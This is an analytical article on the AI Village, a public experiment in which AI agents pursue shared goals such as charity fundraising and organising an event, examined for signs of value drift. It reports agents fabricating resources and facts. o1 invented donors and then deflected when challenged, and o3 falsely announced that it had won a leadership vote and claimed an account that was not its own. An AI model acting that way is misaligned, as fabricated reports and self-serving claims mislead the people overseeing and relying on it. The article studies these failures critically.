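# The AI Village: what a long public run of AI agents shows about value drift

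## What the AI Village is and how its agents work

The AI Village is an experiment in which a group of AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals together for days or weeks at a time while anyone can watch. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop so that it can operate a computer, message others and work towards a goal over many steps. Sage, a US nonprofit, runs the Village through AI Digest, its project for explaining AI capabilities to the public. The first four agents started work on 1 April 2025 according to *How the AI Village works* (2026), by Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, or on 2 April according to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026), the release of the Village's records to researchers.

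Each agent keeps notes that carry over from one goal to the next. The Village therefore lets observers ask, as a short test does not, whether an agent that runs for months ends up pursuing different things from those it pursued at the start. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), a review by Sage staff member Shoshannah Tekofsky, reports that the models of spring 2025 invented contact lists, dropped their goals to work on spreadsheets and gave up in despair, while those of the following winter stayed on task. Drift is only one possible explanation for the difference, because many of the agents running in December had not been there in April, and the tasks and software had also changed.

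### Origins and purpose

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* (2025), he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming the whole thing. In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), Kokotajlo recalls pitching the idea to Sage in August 2024.

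Sage began on a much smaller scale, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. It also dropped the separate goals and gave all four agents the same one, to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Within the first 30 days of running, Sage replaced every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer ones. The roster, meaning the set of models active at a given time, later grew. Binksmith counted more than fifteen agents in June 2026, while Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, puts the roster at 27 in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026).

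Sage's motives are partly educational. In a 2025 funding application, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, the team of three said it wanted to inform policy professionals and members of the public interested in AI, and hoped this would help governments and AI companies make better decisions. The programmer Simon Willison describes Sage as loosely affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

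The Village also has a research purpose. Tekofsky says ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a coding problem or answer a factual question, but not what it will do with an internet connection and an instruction as loose as "raise money for charity". Binksmith says staff want to see what culture emerges over a long period and whether it shifts across months and very different goals, so they rarely remove an agent.

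### One step of an agent's loop

Sage's server takes every agent through the same cycle. It first sends the model a three-part prompt. Staff wrote the first part, which describes the agent's situation, lists its tools and restates the current goal. The second part is the memory file, which the agent wrote for itself. The third is a record of recent events: the latest group chat messages, the agent's latest actions and accompanying thoughts, and a screenshot.

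The model replies in a fixed format that selects one tool. It may type text, click at a pair of coordinates, run a command or post a message in the chat. The server carries out the instruction, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt, and the cycle repeats.

To press a "Publish" button on a web page, an agent's model estimates the button's position from a screenshot and returns it as two numbers. If the estimate is slightly off, the click misses and the next screenshot shows an unchanged page, just as it would if the website were broken. The model has to judge which happened, and its judgement may go into its notes and shape what it tries for weeks. Binksmith said in *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that early models other than Claude often missed their targets, so Sage gave them a function that looks up the coordinates of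 a named button.

The prompt, tools, memory system and rules make up the scaffold, the software around the model. All the agents have nearly the same scaffold. Gemini agents get a few extra reminders about clicking, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, works only through typed commands. Each agent normally has a Google account and a GitHub account, so it can send email, write shared documents and publish code. It sees only its own memory file and learns what the others are doing mainly from the chat.

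Staff set a goal by posting a message, and by 2026 they usually set a new one each Monday. Binksmith estimates that they then intervene with perhaps one to four messages a week. The agents also get outside input from the web and from strangers, who sometimes email them with advice or distractions.

No part of this cycle trains the model. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given prompt. According to Binksmith, the Village uses the same models that people use in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and an agent's experience there changes its prompt, not its weights. One temporary agent in May 2026 is a partial exception. Other Village agents had fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it a little further, on 64 examples to serve as their leader. But that training took place before the agent joined, and its days in the Village only added text to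 its prompt.

### How memory works, and how it goes wrong

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at a time, called its context window, and hours of clicking and chatting would fill it. The scaffold therefore encourages each agent to consolidate its memory after every 40 actions. The agent writes down what it chooses to keep, and the server adds this entry to the end of the agent's memory file. The agent then starts a new session with the updated file in its prompt but without the old screenshots and thoughts.

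When the file grows past a set length, the scaffold prompts the agent to write a shorter version. Binksmith says staff encourage agents to keep as much as they can and want to, and forbid drastically short rewrites, which could erase most of what an agent knows. In an earlier scheme, which he described to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, agents added a line after each chat message or computer session, with the same periodic compression.

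AI Digest published a memory file from the fine-tuned leader that shows the agent's reasoning during a forced rewrite. The agent restates its instructions to keep basically all the information, cut redundancy, produce at least 7,500 characters, and remember that the result will replace the old file exactly. It then notices that the old file breaks off mid-sentence and decides to complete the thought. It also keeps an account of a morning when it opened the Village's own website, saw its own screen mirrored there, mistook it for the screen of another agent in trouble, and tried to help. One rewrite from that day gives wording for the confused messages the agent posted in the chat, while another only describes them. The two files alone don't show whether the agent dropped the wording or made some up.

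An agent that suspects a gap in its memory can fill it only by asking a history-search tool about a range of dates. Another AI model, which sees the full chat transcript for that period, writes the answer. But agents do not always know that they have forgotten something. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

Summaries also tend to keep conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons that came with them, a failure Kozobarich thinks is harder to spot than forgetting. Within a session, an agent can check a claim against its log of actions, but after several summaries only the claim is left. She quotes Claude Opus 4.5: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

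An invented example shows the steps. An agent tries to list a mug in an online shop, but the page does not save. Its notes might then read as follows.

1. At consolidation: "The mug listing did not save. My guess is that the shop limits new accounts, but I have not checked."
2. After one rewrite: "The mug listing did not save, probably because the shop limits new accounts."
3. After two: "The shop limits new accounts, so our listings do not save."
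4. After three: "Don't spend time on the shop. It blocks us."

Each version is an acceptable summary of the one before. The summaries first drop the words "I have not checked", which take up room and give the agent nothing to act on, and then drop "probably". By the fourth version, a guess about one failed click has become a standing instruction, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. The agent could search the history, but it has no reason to, and the search may not find the original guess if the agent never mentioned it in the chat.

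Memory files survive a change of goal, and Tekofsky notes that a retired agent can return later with its memory intact. So the instruction about the shop could still be in the file when the agent is working on something else. Binksmith told the magazine Shaastra, in *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), that the files give a glimpse of the agents' personalities, because each one tends to track different aspects of its day. What an agent writes down is some evidence of what it treats as important, though the wording of the staff's request must also affect what it records.

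### Value drift and four things that resemble it

Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent pursues or treats as important, as distinct from a change in its skill, mood, task or surroundings. For example, an agent might start out trying to get help to poor families and, over some months, come to put a tidy record of its work ahead of anyone receiving help. This would count as drift only if the new priority persisted from session to session, even after somebody showed the agent that the record-keeping was preventing families from getting help. An agent that had merely misjudged what was useful would change course when shown this.

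An agent with fixed weights can still drift, because the agent includes a memory file as well as the model. This file enters the prompt at every step, so a line in it such as "accuracy matters more than reach" can steer thousands of later actions. Another running copy of the same model, with its own memory file, would lack that line and might behave quite differently. One could object that the first copy is only following text in its prompt and that its values are still the ones it got from training. For someone who relies on the agent, this distinction matters less than it may seem, because they deal with the model and its notes together. It does matter for correcting the drift, because editing the file might be enough.

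Several other things can look like drift to a viewer, most obviously a change of model. Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned assigned goals for spreadsheets and that GPT-5.2 has not done so. A viewer who thinks of both as "the OpenAI agent" will think one agent's behavior improved, when in fact Sage's staff had added a different agent. Averages over the whole group can also improve month after month only because better models join and worse ones leave, which is a composition effect.

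A new task can also make an agent's values seem to drift. Sage has asked the agents to cooperate on a fundraiser and, later, to compete at selling merchandise. An agent that shares everything one month and guards its plans the next may be following its instructions both times.

Changes to the scaffold are easier to miss because viewers do not see them. In mid-2025 Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the system prompt contained no reminder of the agents' overall goal, which staff had stated once, at the start. By June 2026 the prompt contained one. If agents wander from their goals less than they used to, this may be partly because they now read the goal at every step. AI Digest therefore tells users of the dataset to read its log of scaffold changes before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

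A false belief in the memory file is the hardest case to distinguish from drift. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of interface errors in its notes, and Tekofsky writes that this led it to expect the next misclick to be a system bug too. An agent in that position, like the imaginary seller of mugs, may stop trying to list products and appear to have lost interest in selling. But it might want sales as much as ever and be wrong about what is preventing them. Correcting the belief and watching whether the agent resumes its efforts would help show which is true. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a note like "Don't spend time on the shop" is both an instruction about priorities and the result of a mistake.

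### What a single run can establish

Sage's staff make modest claims about what the Village shows. Tekofsky calls it "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", meaning that it shows certain behaviours can happen, but another run might have gone quite differently. Each model normally has a single instance with a single accumulated memory, so nobody can tell which of its habits come from the model and which come from what happened to that instance. Tekofsky raises the second possibility, known as path dependence, about Gemini's distrust of its computer, asking whether a fresh copy would have developed the same pattern. The agents also interfere with one another. One agent's false claim can occupy all of them for hours, so it is risky to treat any agent's record as a measure of that model alone. Kozobarich likewise calls the Village closer to a field site than to an experiment, and Binksmith,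 in his talk with Shaastra, compared it to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can enter and study.

A single episode can prove that an agent is capable of sending a stranger an email full of invented facts, but it can't establish value drift, which is a claim about a change and its cause. Even a genuine instance of drift counts as evidence only after somebody has ruled out a different model, a different task, a changed scaffold and a false belief. This matters for a bolder statement in the same review by Tekofsky, that the agents "developed distinct proclivities that overrode explicit instructions over time." The transcripts may well show proclivities that overrode instructions, but it would take separate evidence to show that these developed over time rather than being there from the first day and noticed later.

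### The dispute over its worth

Kokotajlo gave the project $100,000 in 2025 and guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that AI safety funders should spend about $4 million a year on the Village. He calls it a qualitative benchmark for what autonomous agents can do and are inclined to do. He compares it to a row of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney produced from one prompt, which conveys progress better than any score. He also argues that the Village, unlike benchmarks, tests agents on problems nobody has broken into pieces for them, and that it is more likely to reveal things nobody thought to look for. He imagined discovering, for example, that AIs develop in unexpected ways as their memory builds up, or that agents grow more erratic the longer they run without any prospect of reward.

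We can learn somewhat less from the Village than the Midjourney comparison suggests. The Midjourney pictures are informative because the prompt stayed the same while the model changed. In the Village, the task and the other agents in the chat have usually changed too.

Commenters on Kokotajlo's post were divided. One thought the Village was just one of many explorations of model behaviour, and that AI already had enough hype. Kokotajlo answered that he expected to learn about as much from it over the next few years as from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems and whose benchmarks he rates as the most important of their kind. Another commenter would rather have funded benchmarks of honesty and safety. Kokotajlo replied that such tests miss the hard part of the problem, which is to tell whether an AI that knows the rules and passes every test is virtuous or faking it, and whether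 its virtue would survive a change of circumstances. A long public run might help answer those questions, but his reply does not show that the Village, with one copy of each model, can do so.

Others questioned whether the setting was a good test. One commenter complained that people from the AI safety community sometimes helped the agents, which made successes look easier than they would be among strangers. The commenter's own venue had turned down the agents' request to host an event, partly because it would have felt fake. A member of the Village team mostly agreed and said the team was trying out a closed chat. Another critic said that raising money for charity is an unusually kind task, especially when every agent shares it, and that agents told to make as much money as possible might behave less well. The team liked the suggestion but had not yet found a safe way to give the agents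 bank accounts. The lack of such a test seriously limits what the early record can show about values, because an agent's priorities are clearest when doing the decent thing means giving something up.

Some commenters also feared that a good open-ended test of capability would give AI companies a target to train towards. Kokotajlo conceded that this was his main concern too. He called his support a leap of faith that the benefits of informing the public would outweigh the harm of informing the companies.

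The most useful criticism came from Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 to the project through the funding platform Manifund. He wrote on AI Digest's application page that funders should see the Village as science rather than communication, but that it was not yet doing the science well. He found it unclear what to learn from the Village because he did not know how far to trust the setup and because "the effective sample size is tiny." Erik Jenner, who gave $25,000, saw promise in watching different models tackle the same goal in the same surroundings, which he thought gave a good deal of insight into their personalities. He said the open problem was how to get that insight into a usable form.

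Sage has since addressed the first of Becker's doubts by adding a second instance of Claude Opus 4.5, which runs in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference in competence between the two instances, which suggests that the standard scaffold does not hold the models back badly. However, the comparison relied on the staff's impressions and did not cover whether the two instances developed the same goals.

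## The charity fundraiser of 2025 and its repetition in 2026

The Village began with a charity fundraiser in April 2025 that brought in $1,984. A year later, Sage ran a second one with newer and much more capable models, and it brought in $510. Although the task was nearly the same, who took part and under what conditions differed enough that the drop doesn't support the conclusion that the agents had become worse at raising money or cared less about it.

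### How the first campaign went

Much of the day-to-day detail comes from AI Digest's website, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a summary of the goal and a short biography of each agent. These texts carry a warning that they may be inaccurate, and some are. According to the biography in AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, the agent continued "through Day 190", but the same page records that it left on 15 April 2025, after 12 days. The pages also reproduce parts of the agents' memory files, which are better evidence of what the agents believed at the time.

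GPT-4o leaned towards the World Wildlife Fund at first. Then o1 looked up the top charities of GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good a donation does, and the four starting agents soon chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to young children. According to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that the programme could save a life for $3,500. The agents later added Malaria Consortium for donors in the EU who could not give to a US charity, and set a target of $3,500 for each charity.

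Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that donors could see. Tekofsky credits it with the first page on the donation site JustGiving, the Twitter account, a question-and-answer session, a press release and a post on the EA Forum, the main effective altruism discussion site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a JustGiving page at the same time and failed. The Claude models also had trouble with the "I am not a robot" checkbox. Tekofsky writes that they refused to tick it, but AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes several failed attempts, with visitors insisting that the choice was the agent's own. The discrepancy matters because only a refusal to pass as human would be evidence about an agent's values.

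The agents divided the social media sites among themselves, and o1 took Reddit. It tried to collect karma, the points users earn when others approve of their comments, so that it could later post about the fundraiser. Reddit suspended it as a bot before it could do so. o1 also spent six days trying to email a press release. GPT-4o checked donation totals and drafted rewards for fundraising milestones, but it often opened the wrong program, and it began pausing itself for reasons staff could not work out.

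Two of the agents made up information. When Binksmith pressed o1 about its "major donors", it invented three philanthropists and a family foundation. People in the chat were sceptical, and AI Digest's *o1* quotes the agent's reply: "I'm not at liberty to confirm or deny any specific identities just yet." Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, since thanks tend to bring further donations. It wrote the message in Gmail and made up an address to send it to. A person had to explain that debugging would not help because the address did not exist.

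Tekofsky treats the email as a lapse in situational awareness, meaning that the agent never checked whether it had what the task required. That seems right, since the made-up address gained nothing for the agent or the charity. o1's case is more troubling because it defended its invention when challenged, though we can't tell from one exchange whether it was covering up or believed its own story.

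Anyone watching could write in the group chat during this campaign. Visitors and staff helped the agents when they got stuck, for instance by telling them which box on a form took the email address. Other visitors asked for a game of Wordle, an itinerary for Warsaw or maths exercises in Spanish. Some inspired the agents to attempt a page on OnlyFans, a site known for pornography, and Sage had to introduce chat moderation earlier than planned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also explored the connection between effective altruism and the video game company EA Sports. Tekofsky still judges that the agents mostly stayed on target. They followed distractions as they came up and then returned to the fundraiser, so these detours were an effect of their surroundings, not drift.

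Some visitors also gave money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory file lists four gifts to Malaria Consortium, and two of the donors, ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, had names in the same style as visitors to the chat, such as PracticalSlug. One donor sent £100 with the message "Good work, agents!" o1's file records an offer from ConvincingLark to match donations up to $60. At least some people seem to have given because they were following the agents, not only because they cared about malaria or vitamin A.

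### A different team by the end

Sage replaced every starting agent except Claude 3.7 Sonnet during the campaign. According to AI Digest's timeline, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. Tekofsky's day counts put the first two changes about two days earlier. Before it was replaced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had turned down a visitor's suggestion of an upgrade and promised to do better.

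Among the newcomers, GPT-4.1 incorrectly reported what other agents were doing, abandoned tasks it had taken on and wrote documents that nobody used, though it did not pause itself as GPT-4o had. Staff eventually asked it to go to sleep. On Day 34, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*, it posted nearly the same message more than 40 times in half an hour. o3 made images for the campaign and, according to AI Digest's *o3*, set up a spreadsheet to track donations. Gemini 2.5 Pro got around the team's constant file-sharing problems by sending a banner image through another service, LimeWire.

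Between the first week and the last, the team stopped trying to win over Reddit, lost a member that kept falling asleep, and began to produce its own artwork. All of this could have happened without any individual agent changing, because three of the four agents in the last week ran on different models from those of the first week. These three started without the departed agents' memories, so they knew of the early days only what others told them or had written down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent present in both weeks, so it is the only one for which it makes sense to ask whether values changed during the campaign.

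One habit did last through the changes of model. The agents kept writing plans, trackers and reports when they could have been asking people for money, and staff had to urge them to do something else. The agents had this habit from the beginning rather than sliding into it gradually. AI Digest's biography says Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced its first document within minutes of receiving the goal, and AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes the same habit from the fundraiser until that agent retired in February 2026. These accounts don't establish whether the habit grew stronger.

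The memory files also show when the donations came in. The total was $355 in GPT-4o's last file and $400 in o1's, which already lists GPT-4.1 as a teammate. By 23 April Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recorded $1,678, although its figures for the two charities add up to $1,704. If these notes were roughly up to date, the original four agents raised about a fifth of the final sum. Nearly two-thirds came in over the next eight days or so, while GPT-4.1 and o3 were working with the two Claude models. After Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, the team raised only about $300 more in over two weeks. Sage had been replacing agents with more capable ones, so even within the first campaign, more capable teams did not consistently raise more money. A few generous donors may explain the surge in April, since Helen Keller International's 16 supporters had given about $90 each by then.

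Late in the campaign, on Day 35, the agents discovered that each had its own computer. They had believed for weeks that they all shared one. AI Digest reports that on the last day, 9 May, they could not open one another's documents and could no longer use their Twitter accounts. In a final appeal on the EA Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, they reported totals of $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 for Malaria Consortium. Together, these were 28% of their combined target of $7,000.

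### The anniversary campaign

The second fundraiser began around the Village's first anniversary, at the start of April 2026, and raised money for Doctors Without Borders, which provides emergency medical care. The team that signed the 10 April appeal consisted of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which had been on the 2025 team. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined near the end. Most of the Village's older and smaller models were in a separate chat room, playing a role-playing game.

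The new team produced far more than the old one. An AI Digest summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists a 29-page campaign website, two YouTube videos, a quiz, a game about delivering medical supplies and a poem that would unlock at $500 in donations. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, agrees that the agents performed more impressively than a year earlier. But they had much less success finding an audience. GPT-5.4 gathered barely ten followers on Twitter, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds.

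The agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a blogging platform for AI agents. The platform had 37 writers, and Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents on such sites were having repetitive conversations with themselves, and it made a list of threads to avoid. It later described those threads in its memory as a danger to its sanity. GPT-5.4 fell into a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history to see what was going on.

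For the first part of the campaign, the agents were also trying to beat the wrong record. They had seen a figure of $232 on one agent's page and mistaken it for the whole 2025 total. When their own donations reached $235, gemini-3-1-pro announced in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* that they had passed it. An hour and a half before their original deadline on 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) asked readers in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* for another $15 to reach a "stretch goal" of $250, although the agents' donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, had a goal of $5,000.

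Binksmith corrected the mistake on Day 378 (14 April). The agents promptly changed their target, and gemini-3-1-pro, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, called the old figure "a major misconception". Their response suggests that they had wanted to beat the record but were wrong about what it was, though an observer unaware of the error might have thought them unambitious or satisfied with a token effort. The evidence is limited, however, because Tekofsky told them a day later to be more creative and stop just posting links. The livelier campaign that followed may have resulted as much from her message as from the new target.

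People could no longer write in the chat, but a person known as Minuteandone still helped a good deal from outside. According to AI Digest's summary, GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also suggested making a game, and objected that a tool for generating thank-you letters felt like lying because the agents had not written the letters themselves. The agents fixed the problems Minuteandone raised. The campaign closed with $510 from 17 donors.

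### Why more capable agents raised less

Nearly every condition that could affect donations had changed between the two campaigns.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May | Start of April to at least 22 April |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout; GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; later also Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 |
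| Running time | About 2 hours a day, 60 hours in all | 4 hours a day; Sage aimed for a similar total |
| Human access to chat | Open to all viewers | Closed to viewers |
| Outreach rules | No approval system yet | Staff approval for unsolicited messages to people |
| Audience | Human viewers, many of them active in the chat | Fewer human followers; promotion mostly to other AIs |
| Novelty | The first fundraiser run by AI agents | A repeat, with AI agents already in everyday use |
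| Supporters | 26 (17 and 9) | 17 |
| Average gift | About $76 | $30 |
| Sum raised | $1,984 | $510 |

AI Digest's timeline gives 66 "agent hours" for the first campaign, in 2025, but this must be the number of hours the Village was open. The figure is close to Tekofsky's 60 hours of footage, and the three agents that Sage replaced had 90 active hours between them, according to their profiles. Four agents working for 60 hours would total about 240 agent hours.

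Tekofsky thinks the drop happened mainly because fewer people were excited to follow the agents, and their followers had been the main source of donations in 2025. She gives two reasons for the loss of interest. Sage had closed the chat to viewers in August 2025 to see what the agents would do unaided, so viewers could no longer prod or help them there. Agents had also become ordinary, with people using them at work, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer much of a novelty. In the weeks after its launch, by contrast, the Village had received press coverage, and AI Digest told potential funders that its Twitter following had grown from about 800 to about 3,800 by June 2025.

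The donor counts only partly fit this explanation. The number of supporters fell by about a third, from 26 to 17, while the average gift fell by about 60%. If the 17 supporters in 2026 had given the 2025 average, they would have raised almost $1,300. A smaller audience most directly explains the drop in donors, but the smaller gifts need a further explanation, such as fading novelty, a weaker bond with agents that donors could not talk to, or the absence of a few generous people. With so few donors, two or three large gifts could change the average a great deal.

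The choice of charity may have mattered as well. In 2025 the agents could offer effective altruists two charities that GiveWell recommended, with an estimated cost per life saved. In 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the EA Forum that Doctors Without Borders was among the most effective organisations in global health but offered no figures. A forum member replied that the agents' comments were promotional, might count as spam, and did not make clear how the charity was relevant to effective altruism. Different models made the two choices, so the change does not necessarily mean that the agents lost interest in cost-effectiveness.

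The outreach rules and the agents' previous task could explain their apparent preference for talking to other AIs without any change in their priorities. By the later part of the second campaign, they needed staff approval to contact people who had not written to them first, but not to contact AIs outside the Village, as Binksmith explains. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro reports that several requests are awaiting review and that the team is meanwhile using platforms where it may post, including several made for AI agents. The first day's requests had also been lost because of a technical fault. Tekofsky adds that the agents had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village and continued in a similar way.

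Appealing to AIs was of some use too. One message on the donation page is from a Claude Opus 4.6 and "his principal Evan", who had met the Village's agents during an earlier goal. Another donor, according to AI Digest, was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But a campaign aimed at AIs could raise money only if the AIs passed the appeal on to people who could donate.

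The agents raised about three-quarters less in 2026 than in 2025, even though their general ability had risen. Tekofsky rightly rejects the idea that the totals show the 2025 models were more capable. The totals are also a poor measure of values, because they depend on how many people are watching. An indifferent agent with a curious crowd could raise more than one that cares deeply about the cause but has almost no audience. Repeating a goal tells us about the agents only to the extent that other conditions stay the same, and Sage can't control all of them. It could reopen the chat and lift the outreach rule for a third campaign, but it couldn't restore the novelty, since, as Tekofsky notes, the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened.

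## The park event and OpenAI's o3: invented resources and abandoned goals

When the first fundraiser ended in May 2025, Sage let the agents choose their next goal. According to the AI Village blog post *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the agents wanted to write an interactive story. Staff hinted that this was a little unambitious for a team of leading models, so the agents added a suggestion from Twitter and settled on writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person.

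OpenAI's o3, which had joined in mid-April, caused many of the team's difficulties over the next month by claiming to have money, a phone and a mailing list. Later in the year, when staff asked the agents to play games, run a study or write blogs, o3 worked on spreadsheets while other agents did as asked. Of the 2025 agents, o3 looks most like one whose aims changed. But several other explanations are possible, and each fits some episodes better than others.

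### A budget and a phone that did not exist

GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, *Resonance*, in the chat within the first hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides. o3 took charge of finding a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area and immediately invented a budget. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the agents imagined they had $2,000. The figure may have come from the money they had just raised for charity, which was not theirs to spend.

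With this sum in mind, the agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets, comparing wheelchair access and audio equipment. Over 26 days, o3 emailed only one venue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined on 23 May, four. Sonnet negotiated with one venue, then learned that it cost $7,500.

When a public library in Oakland did not reply, Opus 4 decided that somebody should phone. It then realised that the agents could not speak or hear. Sonnet asked staff to make the call, while o3 insisted that it was handling everything. Eventually a viewer pointed out that the library took bookings online.

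o3 also acquired a human name. A viewer had suggested that venues were ignoring the emails because an AI had signed them, so the agents chose pseudonyms and o3 became Olivia Zhao. The volunteer who later hosted the event, Larissa Schiavo, in *PRIMARY HOPE*, recalls o3 insisting that it had a cell phone and that this was its name. It also offered to go to the park and read the story itself. What began as a signature for emails had become part of o3's account of who it was.

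None of these inventions helped o3 achieve another goal. Because of the invented budget, the team pursued venues it could not afford, and the invented phone gave the other agents a reason not to look for a real one. Binksmith thought o3's tendency to use professional-sounding jargon was partly to blame, and that the Village made the problem worse. An agent there has to open a computer session to check a fact, but it can post a confident answer in the chat immediately.

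Other OpenAI models of that period also seem to have had this habit. o1 had already invented donors during the fundraiser. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that o4-mini told the other agents the story was about 4,500 words long without having opened it. o4-mini spent only a few days in the Village and made this claim on its first day, before it had time to drift. The summary also quotes Binksmith telling it to stop making things up.

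### The list of 93 contacts

While the team was preparing to invite people, o3 began referring to a mailing list of 93 contacts that did not exist. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, but Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The empty file may have made it look as if the contacts had existed and been lost.

All four agents then tried to recover the list. Opus 4 searched its mailbox for names and produced a list of the agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version also had the addresses of three venues, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets. According to AI Digest's summary, o3 also reported hashes for the missing files. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, so a file that never existed can't have one.

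The blog says this went on for four days. At two hours a day, that matches Tekofsky's figure of more than eight hours lost. This was about a sixth of the goal's total running time, and the four agents together lost about 32 hours of work. The belief may have lasted longer than the search. The blog places the invention after the hunt for a venue, which staff ended around 10 June, but AI Digest reports that the agents were already mentioning the list on 3 June and that Binksmith was still correcting them on 13 June.

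Several viewers told the agents that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Binksmith told them, "I think one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it". Once o3's claim was in every agent's memory file, the agents took each new mention of the list in the chat as confirmation and recorded it again. A viewer's denial added only one line to a file that already mentioned the list many times. The AI Village blog later described this as a general problem with the memory files: repeated entries outweigh a single correction.

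The list of 93 interested contacts was a false memory, and the agents' aim of getting people to the event stayed the same throughout. A real list would have been the most useful thing they had, and when they finally accepted that this one was imaginary, they went back to looking for guests. In the same month, Gemini 2.5 Pro made some attractive artwork for the story but gave up when it had trouble sharing the files, even though they did exist. How long an agent keeps at a task is therefore a poor measure of how much the task matters to its goal or to the agent.

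### The vote on o3's leadership

While the agents were discussing their roles, o3 gave itself the title of "ops lead". Binksmith says that from then on it was keen to tell the others what to do. Viewers in the chat eventually urged the agents to hold an election. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that Sonnet voted for o3 to stay, Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini accidentally abstained because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default.

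Viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 announced, without checking, that it had won. Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. o3 then gave up the position.

This episode is harder to excuse than the mailing list episode because the false result benefited the agent that made it up. The blog post calls o3's conduct close to "baby's-first-power-seeking" and lists later examples, in which o3 claimed to own a survey account that belonged to another agent and put itself in charge of the document that tracked everyone's test results. The post also reports that staff never found o3 stating an intention to lie.

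A more innocent explanation is that o3 was guessing. When it lacked a piece of information, it often wrote in something plausible, and by Sage's account it did so even with an empty memory file. If its notes already listed it as the leader, the most plausible guess was that it had won. Guessing does not explain why o3 kept claiming central roles in the first place, which the blog describes as a separate tendency that none of the other agents shared.

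Even if o3 did want to be in charge, it would be value drift only if o3 came to want this during its time in the Village. That could happen if an agent picks up a title in conversation, writes it down, and then reads at every step that leading is its job. It is just as possible that o3 would have taken charge of any group from the start. AI Digest has counted how often each agent directs others and how often others direct it. Of the 17 models that had been in the Village by the time o3 left, only o4-mini had a higher hourly rate of orders given minus orders received. But this rate is an average over o3's whole stay, so it cannot show whether the rate rose during that time.

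### The evening in Dolores Park

Staff told the agents to forget about venues and pick a park, and o3 promptly chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. Two days before the event the agents thought nobody had signed up, until Opus 4 checked the form and found eight names. They still needed a host, so Sonnet asked for one on Twitter. The volunteer was Schiavo, who worked for Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights.

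On 18 June Schiavo read the story aloud and the audience voted at each branch. After the first vote, the next slide made no sense, and the agents fixed it while people waited. Attendance was 23 according to the project's blog and about 25 according to AI Digest's summary. Schiavo's own estimates, "20-odd" and "25 or so", fit either figure. She already knew many of the attendees.

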